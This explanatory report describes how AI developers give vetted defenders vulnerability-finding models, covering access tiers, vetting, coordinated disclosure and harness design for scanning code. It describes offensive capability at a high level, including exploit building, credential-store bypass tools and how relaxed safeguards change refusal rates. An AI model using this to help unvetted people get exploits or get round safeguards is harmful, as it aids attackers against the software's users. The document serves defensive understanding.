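# AI vulnerability-finding tools for outside defenders: how the large partner programmes work and what they have achieved

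## Software vulnerabilities, disclosure and the AI partner programmes

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do something the program's owner did not permit, such as reading another person's messages or taking control of a machine. Specialists have searched for such flaws for decades, by hand and with automated tests. By 2025 AI models could do much of this searching without help, and in 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI began giving vetted outside organisations their strongest models for the task through partner programmes. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 and merged it into a broader programme in October; OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. The participants are supposed to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers get similarly strong models. Finding a flaw is only the first step in that work, as the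 history of a single flaw shows.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library: a body of code, free for anyone to read, that other programs use to encrypt a connection or to check who is at the other end of it. Billions of devices use it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme from May. Part of the library's job is to check certificates. When a phone connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a digital document in which a trusted authority confirms by its signature that the site belongs to the bank. In March 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, found a gap in the way wolfSSL checked those signatures. An attacker could forge a certificate and the library would accept it. The visitor to a fake bank or email site would then see nothing wrong. heise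 online's *Security vulnerability*, a German news report, described the danger in similar terms: attackers could lure people to servers of their own over a connection that looked trustworthy.

Mythos Preview caught what wolfSSL, the company behind the library, had missed despite extensive testing. wolfSSL tests every proposed change automatically, runs static analysis (programs that inspect code without executing it) and fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of malformed input to see whether it fails), and pays thousands of dollars a month to test the code with Claude Opus and other AI models. The company wrote that account partly to thank Anthropic, but a firm that sells security has little to gain from exaggerating what its own tests missed.

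A model first produces a candidate, a possible vulnerability that nobody has yet checked. Someone then has to triage it, which means reproducing it, deciding whether it is real and new, and judging how serious it is. A candidate that a human reviewer has reproduced and judged real is a confirmed finding. Anthropic's own security team triaged the wolfSSL flaw. It had strong evidence because Mythos Preview had also built an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of the vulnerability. An exploit is the most convincing proof that a flaw exists. A vulnerability can sit in a program for years without doing harm, but an exploit lets someone use it in an attack.

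Anthropic notified wolfSSL on 26 March 2026, the day it logged the flaw, and wolfSSL acknowledged the message the same day, according to Anthropic's public record of the case, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*. Such a private notice is called a report. It goes to the maintainer, the person or group responsible for an open-source project, or to the vendor, the organisation that makes and supports a product. wolfSSL is both, a company with its own offices and test hardware that maintains an open-source library. Many maintainers are volunteers without these resources, and a report that wolfSSL can handle in a working day may take one of them a weekend.

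Another common route for a report is a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports, often run through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a survey of reporting channels by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, found that Anthropic receives reports about its own systems through HackerOne and OpenAI through Bugcrowd. Coordinating bodies, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), can help when a finder cannot reach the vendor or when one flaw affects many products.

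On 30 March wolfSSL reserved the identifier CVE-2026-5194. CVE is the international list of published vulnerabilities, and its numbers, each made up of a year and a serial number, let people confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. Outsiders could not see the details until the entry, MITRE's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026), became public on 9 April, a day after the repair. (MITRE is the US non-profit that runs the list, but wolfSSL issues the numbers for its own software.) wolfSSL's entry credits the find to Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, whereas Anthropic's record credits Claude, so a count of AI-found flaws based only on CVE credits would miss this one.

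The entry also carries a severity rating, usually low, medium, high or critical, which is often based on a numerical score from 0 to 10. wolfSSL scored this flaw at 9.3, which is critical. Claude had also rated it critical, and no outside firm rated it. The model, a security firm and the maintainer may all rate the same flaw differently, so a count of "critical" vulnerabilities means little unless the reader knows who rated them. The rating also does not measure how many people were exposed. The flaw affected only copies of wolfSSL built with a certain combination of signature methods switched on, so the billions of devices that use the library are an upper limit on the number affected.

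The company released a patch, a code change that removes the flaw, in wolfSSL 5.9.1 on 8 April, thirteen days after the report. The release addressed 22 CVEs, more than the company had filed in any previous full year, and eight of them came from Anthropic's findings, according to wolfSSL (2026). The company says it takes 36 hours on average to go from report to fix. This release took longer, presumably because it combined many fixes.

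A patch protects a device only once it is installed. News of the wolfSSL update had reached the public security mailing list run by Openwall (2026) by 14 April, with advice to install it. But wolfSSL is often embedded in routers, industrial controllers and other equipment, whose makers must build the new version into their own software and then persuade owners to update. Some older devices may never receive it, according to BeyondMachines' security advisory *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices*. The time between a fix's release and its installation, called the patch gap, is dangerous because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what the patch changed.

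On 21 April CISA added a note to the CVE entry that it knew of no exploitation of the wolfSSL flaw. As far as is known, then, the flaw was not a zero-day in the strict sense, which is a vulnerability that attackers were already using when it became public. Many writers use the term more loosely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement that launched the programme, reported thousands of zero-days, meaning flaws that the software's developers did not know about. It did not mean that thousands of attacks were under way. The wolfSSL flaw was a zero-day in this looser sense until 26 March.

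Anthropic waited until 2 June, 55 days after the patch, to publish its technical account. This practice of reporting a flaw privately, allowing time for a fix and then publishing is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *SoK* (2026), a review by Lbath, Suri and colleagues of the evidence on AI and vulnerability research, explains that the finder gives the maintainer a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before the details are published. The delay protects users who have no patch yet, and the deadline keeps the maintainer from postponing a fix indefinitely.

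"Disclosure" can mean either reporting a flaw privately or publishing it, so *report* and *publication* are clearer terms. Anthropic used both senses in its May update when it described the convention of disclosing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, which is publication, and counted the bugs it had disclosed to maintainers, which are reports. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 vulnerabilities as disclosed by 2 November. Those were reports, and the company knew of patches for only 629 of them. Lbath and colleagues are counting published CVE entries when they write that disclosures more than doubled in 2026, so their figure is not comparable with Anthropic's.

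### Why defenders need a head start

Attackers and defenders who search for vulnerabilities both learn where a flaw is and often how to trigger it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The same request could come from someone who plans to patch the code or someone who plans to break into a system that runs it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the same reason for the safeguards that block most security work on its publicly available models. A request for a working exploit doesn't distinguish the two kinds of user either, since a careful defender also wants one as proof of the flaw. Lbath and colleagues divide vulnerability research into four tasks (finding a flaw, validating it, patching it and validating the patch) and regard only patching as primarily defensive.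 A developer that wants to favour defenders therefore has to consider who is asking and how early they get the model.

Timing matters because defenders have more work to do than attackers. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it the same day, and one good flaw may be enough. A defender has to confirm the flaw, write a patch that does not break anything else, release it and wait for others to install it. If both sides received the same model at the same time, the attacker would be ahead on every flaw both found. Defender-first programmes address this by letting defenders begin sooner. Anthropic describes Glasswing as giving them "a head start".

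The older practice of coordinated disclosure already gave defenders some time, but it assumes that nobody else is likely to find a flaw during the 90 days that the finder and maintainer keep it secret. That assumption used to be reasonable, but AI models weaken it. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate, made before such models existed, that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. The figure may be much too low when thousands of people can point similar models at the same popular library, though nobody has yet produced a better one.

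How long the partners' head start lasts depends on how soon other developers have comparable models. In June 2026 Anthropic expected others to match its models' cyber capabilities within six to 12 months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations*. By one measure, a competitor came close sooner. GLM 5.3 was released in August as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's controls. In a benchmark test on flaws in browser engines, it built complete exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview did, according to Lbath and colleagues. However, benchmark targets are prepared, and real software is harder to exploit. On code that experts had already examined for years, the same review found expert-level reliability only in systems restricted to partners, so the partners still had a lead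 in November, though a smaller one.

Even a year's head start is short compared with the time repairs take. Lbath and colleagues measured how quickly vendors fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers, and found a median of 96 to 119 days in every year since 2016. At that pace, a typical flaw reported more than three months into a six-month head start would still be unpatched when the head start ended. Partners who search their own code can move faster because they don't need an outside maintainer's agreement. Public records offer some reassurance to those who do. The time from publication to attack had not noticeably shortened by autumn 2026, though the feared rush of AI-built exploits may still come.

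### The programmes from 2024 to late 2026

AI systems were finding real flaws well before anyone set up a partner programme. In 2024 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent (a model that plans and carries out a task over many steps), reported previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. By 2025 systems entered in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had found and patched flaws in open-source projects, including some that the organisers had planted. According to Lbath and colleagues, agents could find, validate and patch real vulnerabilities without human intervention by October 2025.

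OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, with identity checks for security users and $10 million in credits for defensive work. On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 11 May OpenAI announced Daybreak, which combined its models with the code-scanning tool Codex Security and included Trusted Access for Cyber as one of three levels of access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak uses Codex Security to identify risky attack paths* (2026). Both companies expanded their programmes in June. Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations into Glasswing (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and OpenAI added tools for automating patches (OpenAI,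 *Daybreak*, 2026).

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program and moved existing members to the least restricted of the program's three access tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Two days later the company began offering open-source projects free scans as part of its wider Cyber Mission. In that announcement, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that this had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. OpenAI has kept the Daybreak name. It is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to the programme's home page, OpenAI's *Daybreak*. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a new model for the programme, trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set.

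## Choosing who gets access and in what form

A developer that wants defenders to benefit from a strong model can give it to organisations it selects. It can also take applications, check who the applicants are and lift some restrictions for those who pass. Or it can keep the model and share only its results, such as a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic and OpenAI use all of these methods between them, and a few large security companies take part in nearly every one. The more people a developer admits, the less it can know about each, so wider arrangements usually put tighter limits on what users can get from the model.

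### Organisations that the developer picks

Project Glasswing began as the narrowest arrangement. Its named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Most make software or hardware that other companies build on. The other early members, unnamed in the launch announcement, could run Mythos Preview on their own code and on open-source projects. Anthropic expected partners to look for flaws in source code, examine compiled programs without seeing the source, and carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system that show how a real attack might succeed.

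Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay for running the model. Shared evenly among the first 50 or so organisations, that would have been about $2 million each. After using up the credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company was charging from $8 and $40 respectively for a stronger successor, about two thirds less. Most organisations probably found it harder to gain access to the model than to pay for it.

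The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic invited in June came from more than 15 countries. They included organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors with few members in the first group, and many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Its announcement didn't name the new members, but according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Neither is mainly a software maker, so Anthropic presumably admitted them for reasons other than how many people rely on their code.

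The 100-million figure measures how much harm an attack could do. That is a reasonable way to ration a scarce model, because a single repair at a large vendor protects every customer who installs it. But the figure doesn't measure how much help an organisation needs. Apple and Google already employ some of the best security researchers in the world. A company that makes software for a few dozen clinics may employ none, and an attack can still hurt the clinics' patients. The figure is also Anthropic's own estimate, and the announcement gives excluded organisations no way to check it.

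New partners had to meet security requirements before they got the model. Anthropic did not list these in June, but they may have resembled its later rules for Specialized Access, the tier Glasswing members moved to in October. Under those rules, an applicant must attest that its staff sign in by a method that a fake login page cannot capture, and that it replaces its API keys (the passwords that programs use to call the model) at least every seven days. It must also control its employees' devices and outgoing network connections, and run background checks. A thief who took over a partner's account could use the model with few restrictions, so the requirements protect outsiders as well as the partner.

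Picking organisations one at a time limits how many can get access. By early June more than 200 companies and governments had it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and others had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and no company can vet that many by hand. Lobbying also favours organisations that already know someone at the developer, regardless of how important their software is.

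Another weakness is that, since the move to Specialized Access, some Glasswing members probably have more freedom than a similar organisation would get if it applied today. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the current rulebook, reserves that tier for teams with permission to attack systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers, and says most critical-infrastructure organisations working on defence do not need it. Yet Glasswing members entered the tier without fresh approval for the current models, and many had joined to search their own code. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid taking abilities away from partners in the middle of their work, but anyone starting a new programme can match access to the task from the beginning.

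### Verified users in tiers

A week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. The company preferred to grant access by clear criteria, above all strong identity checks, which it hoped to automate over time. It planned to expand Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

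In April, individuals applied to OpenAI's Trusted Access programme by verifying their identity online, and company teams applied through their OpenAI account representative (SecureWorld, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*, 2026). Individuals submitted a photo of a government ID, which the verification firm Persona processed (Willison, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). People who passed could use OpenAI's ordinary models with fewer refusals. Those willing to prove more about their work could also request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less often and to analyse compiled programs. At first, only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers received it.

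OpenAI's criteria were open, but its most prominent participants were fairly similar to Glasswing's. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 early participants. Eight were banks or investment firms, and five (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners. OpenAI gave credits from its $10 million grant fund to more specialised recipients, including Semgrep and Socket, which work on the security of software components, and the research firms Calif and Trail of Bits. By June OpenAI had also set up partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, including ENISA.

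OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with an example. A user wants to check a fix for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and asks for a working exploit. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a harmless version scanner instead. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tries it on a test service. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. It intended the early version to refuse less often than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable.

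Defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI reorganised its programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. A separate filter may block a request before the model answers, or the model may decline it because of its training. Blue removed the filter for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model at the time. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to decline less.

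The gap between the tiers is large for offensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model under Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber under Red completed 95.0%. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. Blue therefore barely helps anyone who needs to build complex exploits, but the test reveals little about its value for everyday defence, because OpenAI chose requests that it wants refused for most users.

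The higher tier also gives its users tools that a criminal would want. In one of OpenAI's published comparisons, GPT-5.6-Cyber accepted a request for a tool that gets around the password store on Apple computers and decrypts a browser's saved cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. A penetration tester may need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could steal. A criminal could use the same code to steal accounts, and OpenAI has to rely on vetting and monitoring to prevent that.

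Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now works in much the same way. Until October it offered a single level of access to the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all including Mythos. Anthropic and OpenAI had the following rules in force in late November and early December 2026.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main permitted work | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Triage and validation of flaws, malware analysis, response to attacks | Identity or business check; multi-factor sign-in; no default limit on users |
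| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Evidence of offensive security work; background checks; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised high-risk testing of critical systems | In-depth review with the US government; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Triage, code review, malware analysis, checking of patches | Identity or business check; physical security key for individuals |
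| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Separate approval and stronger checks; further approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

(A red team is a group that plays the attacker against its own organisation or a client.)

Anthropic's entry-level tier, Defense Access, includes its strongest model for cybersecurity, Mythos 5.2, with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI's entry-level tier, Daybreak Blue, relaxes safeguards only on older models such as GPT-6 Sol and keeps the standard ones on its newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In April, Anthropic restricted a Mythos model to about 50 organisations. By December, an individual with a paid plan and a passport could apply for a better Mythos model and expect an answer in two days.

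OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out how an organisation joins Daybreak. The organisation fills in a form, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides which tier suits it. Even after approval, an administrator must switch Daybreak on for particular staff or projects, and someone using OpenAI's coding tool Codex through a ChatGPT account must also turn it on before making a request. This is a sensible precaution, since most of a company's work does not need a model with fewer safeguards. Organisations using Red must also sign in through a central company account, and by default those calling GPT-6 Cyber from their own programs can do so only from network addresses they have registered.

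Individuals face different checks. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key, a small device they plug in or tap to sign in. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. OpenAI announced in August that it would require the physical keys from 1 September, but later gave existing users until 1 October. Members who switch off the extra account security can lose access, and must prove their identity again and reapply to get it back.

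Anthropic requires the most evidence for Red Team Access. A penetration-testing firm can qualify with a recent CVE credit in its own name, a testing accreditation, full membership of an international body for incident responders, or the right to issue CVE numbers. A smaller firm without any of these must have been a registered business for at least a year, have two testers with recognised certificates, have public information about its services, and provide a recent client reference or redacted document. A company's own red team must show that its employer has a serious security programme and that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Reviews should take two weeks, though high demand has made them slower.

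Publishing the list of evidence lets applicants see in advance what they are missing. Both companies still keep considerable discretion. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers the legal environment in which an applicant operates, the chance that someone could divert the model or force the applicant to share it, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which is a matter of judgement. OpenAI says it does not offer Daybreak in every region and that its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Automation can also go wrong. OpenAI removed some individual Blue users after a technical fault and asked them to verify themselves again.

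A developer learns from an identity check whom to hold responsible, but not what that person intends to do. For many of its security requirements, Anthropic also relies on the applicant's own declaration that it meets them. The companies therefore watch how members use the models. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default to look for misuse. That is awkward for a bank or a hospital supplier that does not want its code on someone else's servers. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data in storage they control while automated checks continue. OpenAI also grants zero data retention, under which it stores no customer data, but does so separately from Daybreak.

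Members also face limits on whose systems they work on and what they may do. OpenAI allows Daybreak only on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test, and bars members from passing their access on to customers. In every tier, Anthropic bans attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage. Work for clients needs separate approval, even for a security firm already in the programme.

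### Findings and patches without the model

Anthropic uses its scanning product, Claude Security, to reach organisations that it has not vetted for direct access. The company opened the product to business customers in a public beta in the spring, using its Opus models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced on 21 August that scans could run on Mythos 5, and in November the company moved them to Mythos 5.2. Customers do not have to join the Cyber Verification Program to run these scans, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*.

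A user connects a code repository and starts a scan. Mythos reads the code, and the product lists its findings, each with a type of weakness, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. The user can open a fix in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but from then on works with the models their account normally includes. A person must approve each patch. The user can never type a question to Mythos, so they cannot ask it for an exploit or persuade it to attack another system.

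Anthropic reasons that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer a model directly. This is partly persuasive, because a patch helps an attacker less than a working exploit does, and a fixed task is easier to monitor than an open conversation. But a finding is still sensitive because it reveals where a flaw is. Anyone can copy a public open-source library into their own repository and connect it to the tool, and a list of the library's unpatched flaws would be useful to a criminal as well as to its maintainer.

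According to Anthropic, the terms of use address this by limiting scans to code that the customer or its company owns and has the right to scan, and they exclude code owned by or licensed from others. A dishonest customer could ignore the terms, though Anthropic would at least have a business account to trace. The rule also restricts honest customers, because nearly every commercial product contains open-source components licensed from others. Read literally, the terms forbid scanning those components, however much the product depends on them.

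Output-only access suits an organisation that wants to find and fix flaws in its own code, but it is a poor substitute for the model in most other security work. A penetration tester needs to try an attack, see how the system responds and change course. Someone investigating a break-in has to ask questions that nobody anticipated. A researcher who doubts a finding may want an exploit to check it, and the user of a scanner cannot ask for one.

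Other companies' products can bring the same abilities to more defenders. By August many security firms had built tools on Claude Opus, and Anthropic was working with partners to add Mythos 5. A hospital that already pays for such a tool could receive alerts or patches from Mythos without dealing with Anthropic. The partner designs the interface so that the model does one defined job in the background, and both companies monitor for abuse.

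Anthropic's rules for these arrangements depend on how much the customer can steer the model. In a managed service, the security firm's own staff use Claude on the customer's behalf and hand over only results they have reviewed. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, customers run the tool themselves but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. In October, Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services. By December, it also accepted them for constrained products that do defensive work and retain data. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

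OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which began in June with 28 security and consulting firms, most closely resembles the managed service. Its members included Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. At first, members could build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into what they sold. In August OpenAI opened both Daybreak tiers to partners, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). The partner keeps the model, agrees with the customer what it may test, and reviews findings before anyone acts on them. Because the partner's specialists can use the Red tier, a customer can commission penetration tests and red-team exercises that Claude Security cannot provide.

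These arrangements can reach far more organisations than either company could vet. A single partner may have thousands of customers, and none of them has to prove anything to the AI developer. Safety then depends heavily on the partner, which has to notice if a client asks it to test someone else's system. Customers also have to pay. Anthropic says Claude Security requires its Enterprise plan, a premium seat for each user and credits for each scan. A consultancy's time is usually expensive too.

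### What three applicants could get

Suppose a company with 60 employees sells patient-record software to hospitals. Its product uses a small open-source library for reading medical images, which one volunteer maintains in the evenings. A researcher who works alone and lives partly on bug bounties has become interested in the library. All three are defenders, but the current rules would treat them very differently.

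The software company had little chance of entering Glasswing. Anthropic added healthcare, among other sectors, in June, but a successful attack on this company would probably affect far fewer than 100 million people. Specialized Access would not suit it either, since Anthropic does not admit organisations to that tier merely for running critical infrastructure. Defense Access would suit it well. An administrator would submit the company's registration details and a description of its security work, and could then add staff, with no limit on numbers by default. From 15 December the company would also need phishing-resistant sign-in and could no longer use long-lived API keys. Making these changes might take a small technical team a few days.

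Under Anthropic's rules, the company's search of its own product counts as internal use, but testing a hospital's systems for the hospital is customer work and would need separate approval. If the company has no security specialist, it would probably do better with Claude Security, or with a Daybreak partner whose staff can check the findings. Claude Security's terms would still exclude the image library from the scan, although a flaw in it could expose every hospital that uses the product.

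The researcher could not have joined Glasswing, which was for organisations, but qualifies for an entry-level tier at either company. Anthropic would ask for a passport or other photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. Under its rules, independent bug-bounty research and coordinated disclosure count as internal use, so the researcher may study the image library even though someone else maintains it. OpenAI would want a security key as well, and would relax its safeguards only on older models. Neither company would let an individual apply for the tier that covers exploit development.

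That restriction matters because bounty programmes and maintainers often want an exploit as proof. Defense Access covers validating a flaw, but it isn't always clear where validation ends and exploit development begins, so some legitimate requests will fail. The researcher could set up a testing firm and apply for Red Team Access. A recent CVE credit in the firm's name might be enough evidence of its work, though the firm would still have to meet the security requirements. Claude Security doesn't help, because the researcher's job is to examine other people's code.

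The volunteer maintainer also qualifies for Defense Access and Daybreak Blue. Both require a paid plan, and Mythos costs extra on Anthropic's cheapest one, Pro. Glasswing could have helped only indirectly, if a member such as the Linux Foundation had chosen to scan the library. Claude Security requires an Enterprise plan, which makes little sense for one unpaid person. The special schemes for open-source projects matter more to this applicant than the standard tiers.

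Anthropic's free scans are one such scheme, and its $35 million Defender Advantage Fund gives credits to organisations that help maintainers secure their projects. OpenAI's Codex for Open Source, which provides free security scanning, had reached more than 1,000 projects by April. Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with Trail of Bits, offers more help to fewer projects. OpenAI says participants receive a ChatGPT Pro subscription, credits and conditional access to Codex Security, and that human researchers check findings and remove duplicates before the maintainer sees them. More than 30 projects had signed up by June. The first included cURL, Go and Python, which are among the best-known open-source projects, so a little-known image library could wait some time to be included.

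## Searching a codebase with a model

An organisation that receives a strong model might simply open its code in an AI coding assistant and ask for vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of internet applications, began that way in 2025, before it joined Glasswing, and got poor results. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) estimates that one session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the places an attacker might try. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and when this fills up, the assistant condenses what it has read and may lose an important early finding. It also pursues one idea at a time, whereas a thorough search has to test thousands.

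Defenders run the model inside a harness, which is software that divides up the work, gives the model tools, runs its tests and stores the results. Most of the practical knowledge that partners have published is about the harness.

### From map to report

Cloudflare's harness begins by mapping the code. One agent reads the repository from the top down and hands each subsystem to a helper. The agents produce a document that explains how to build the program, where outside data enters it, and where its trusted parts meet untrusted ones. Every later agent gets this document, so none has to work out the layout again.

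The map helps the defender write a threat model, which describes what could go wrong, who might cause it and what to do about it. Anthropic's *threat-model*, a set of instructions that takes Claude through the task, includes a test for telling threats from vulnerabilities. If patching one line of code makes an entry disappear, the entry was a vulnerability. For the company that sells patient-record software, "an outsider reads patients' files" is a threat, and it remains even after the company fixes a vulnerability such as a page that doesn't check who is asking. The defender also uses the threat model to set priorities, such as checking a login page that anyone on the internet can reach before a maintenance script that only administrators run. In one mode, Claude interviews the application's owner, who may know things about how it is used that aren't in the code.

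The harness then divides the search into small jobs. Cloudflare has each job look for one kind of attack in one area of code, and typically runs about fifty agents at once, each with a few helpers. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gives each job a single target file and a temporary virtual machine. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the central instruction amounts to telling the model that there is a bug in this part of the code and asking it to find the bug and build a test for it. Many files must have no such bug, and Cloudflare found that a model asked for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, so an instruction like Mozilla's only works if something then checks the answers.

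Much of that checking happens inside the job. The agent forms a hypothesis, such as that the program never checks the length of a certain input, and writes a test that should expose the error. The harness compiles and runs the test in an isolated workspace. If the error doesn't appear, the agent reads the result, revises its hypothesis and tries again. Mozilla considers this testing loop the key feature of a good harness. In its earlier experiments, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale.

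At Cloudflare, a second agent then tries to disprove each candidate. It works from a different prompt and cannot report new flaws. The company says this removes far more noise than telling the first agent to be careful. The harness also merges candidates that share a root cause. Because models drift towards kinds of attack that have already worked, it sends thinly covered areas back for another pass.

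Cloudflare regards the tracing stage as the most important. A flaw in a shared library is urgent only if an attacker's input can reach it, so the harness assigns one agent to each program that uses the library to look for a path from the outside. If the agent finds one, the harness creates new search jobs in that program. Cloudflare asks the model separately whether the code is faulty and whether an attacker can reach it, because this improves the model's answers to both questions. A final agent writes a report in a fixed format that other software can sort and search. People still need to triage the candidates, but the list is much better than a chat session would produce.

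### Flaws that crash a program and flaws that do not

Automatic tests work best on memory errors. C and C++ programs manage memory directly, so a mistake can make them read or write beyond the space set aside for a piece of data, or keep using a space after giving it up. The program may then crash. Even if it doesn't, a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer can stop it at the moment of the invalid access and show where the error occurred. A reviewer can interpret that evidence without knowing what the program is for, because no correct program uses memory it has already given up.

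Such a proof may need very little. One of the Firefox bugs was triggered by a tiny test page containing a table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a number the browser used to lay out the table. Fuzzers had missed the bug for years. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that fuzzers and similar tools had already made some kinds of flaw easier to find, especially where a crash or a checker's alarm could serve as evidence. Models can now set up those older tools as well. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers at Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing lab with dozens of entry points in less than a day, and they would expect the same job to take at least several weeks by hand.

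Memory errors are easy to confirm, but they also produce many false alarms. Cloudflare consistently saw more false alarms in C and C++ projects than in projects written in languages such as Rust, whose compiler prevents most of these errors. A model reading C code can flag possible overflows in many places, but a test can settle most of these cases without taking up anyone's time.

A missing authorisation check is harder to confirm. Suppose the patient-record software lets a receptionist at one hospital open another hospital's files. Nothing crashes and the memory checker reports nothing, because the program is running as written. To demonstrate the flaw, a tester needs a running copy of the system with accounts at two hospitals, and has to know that receptionists are not supposed to see those files. If the two hospitals share patients, the access may be intended, and the rule may be written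 in a contract that the model was not given.

Some flaws involve both memory and trust. In one that Mozilla fixed, an attacker who had already taken over the part of Firefox that displays web pages could use it to send any image to a more privileged part for decoding. To do harm, the attacker would also have needed a flaw in the image decoder, and the report did not identify one. The case for a fix rested on a judgement about which inputs the privileged part should trust, a kind of reasoning Mozilla describes as difficult to automate.

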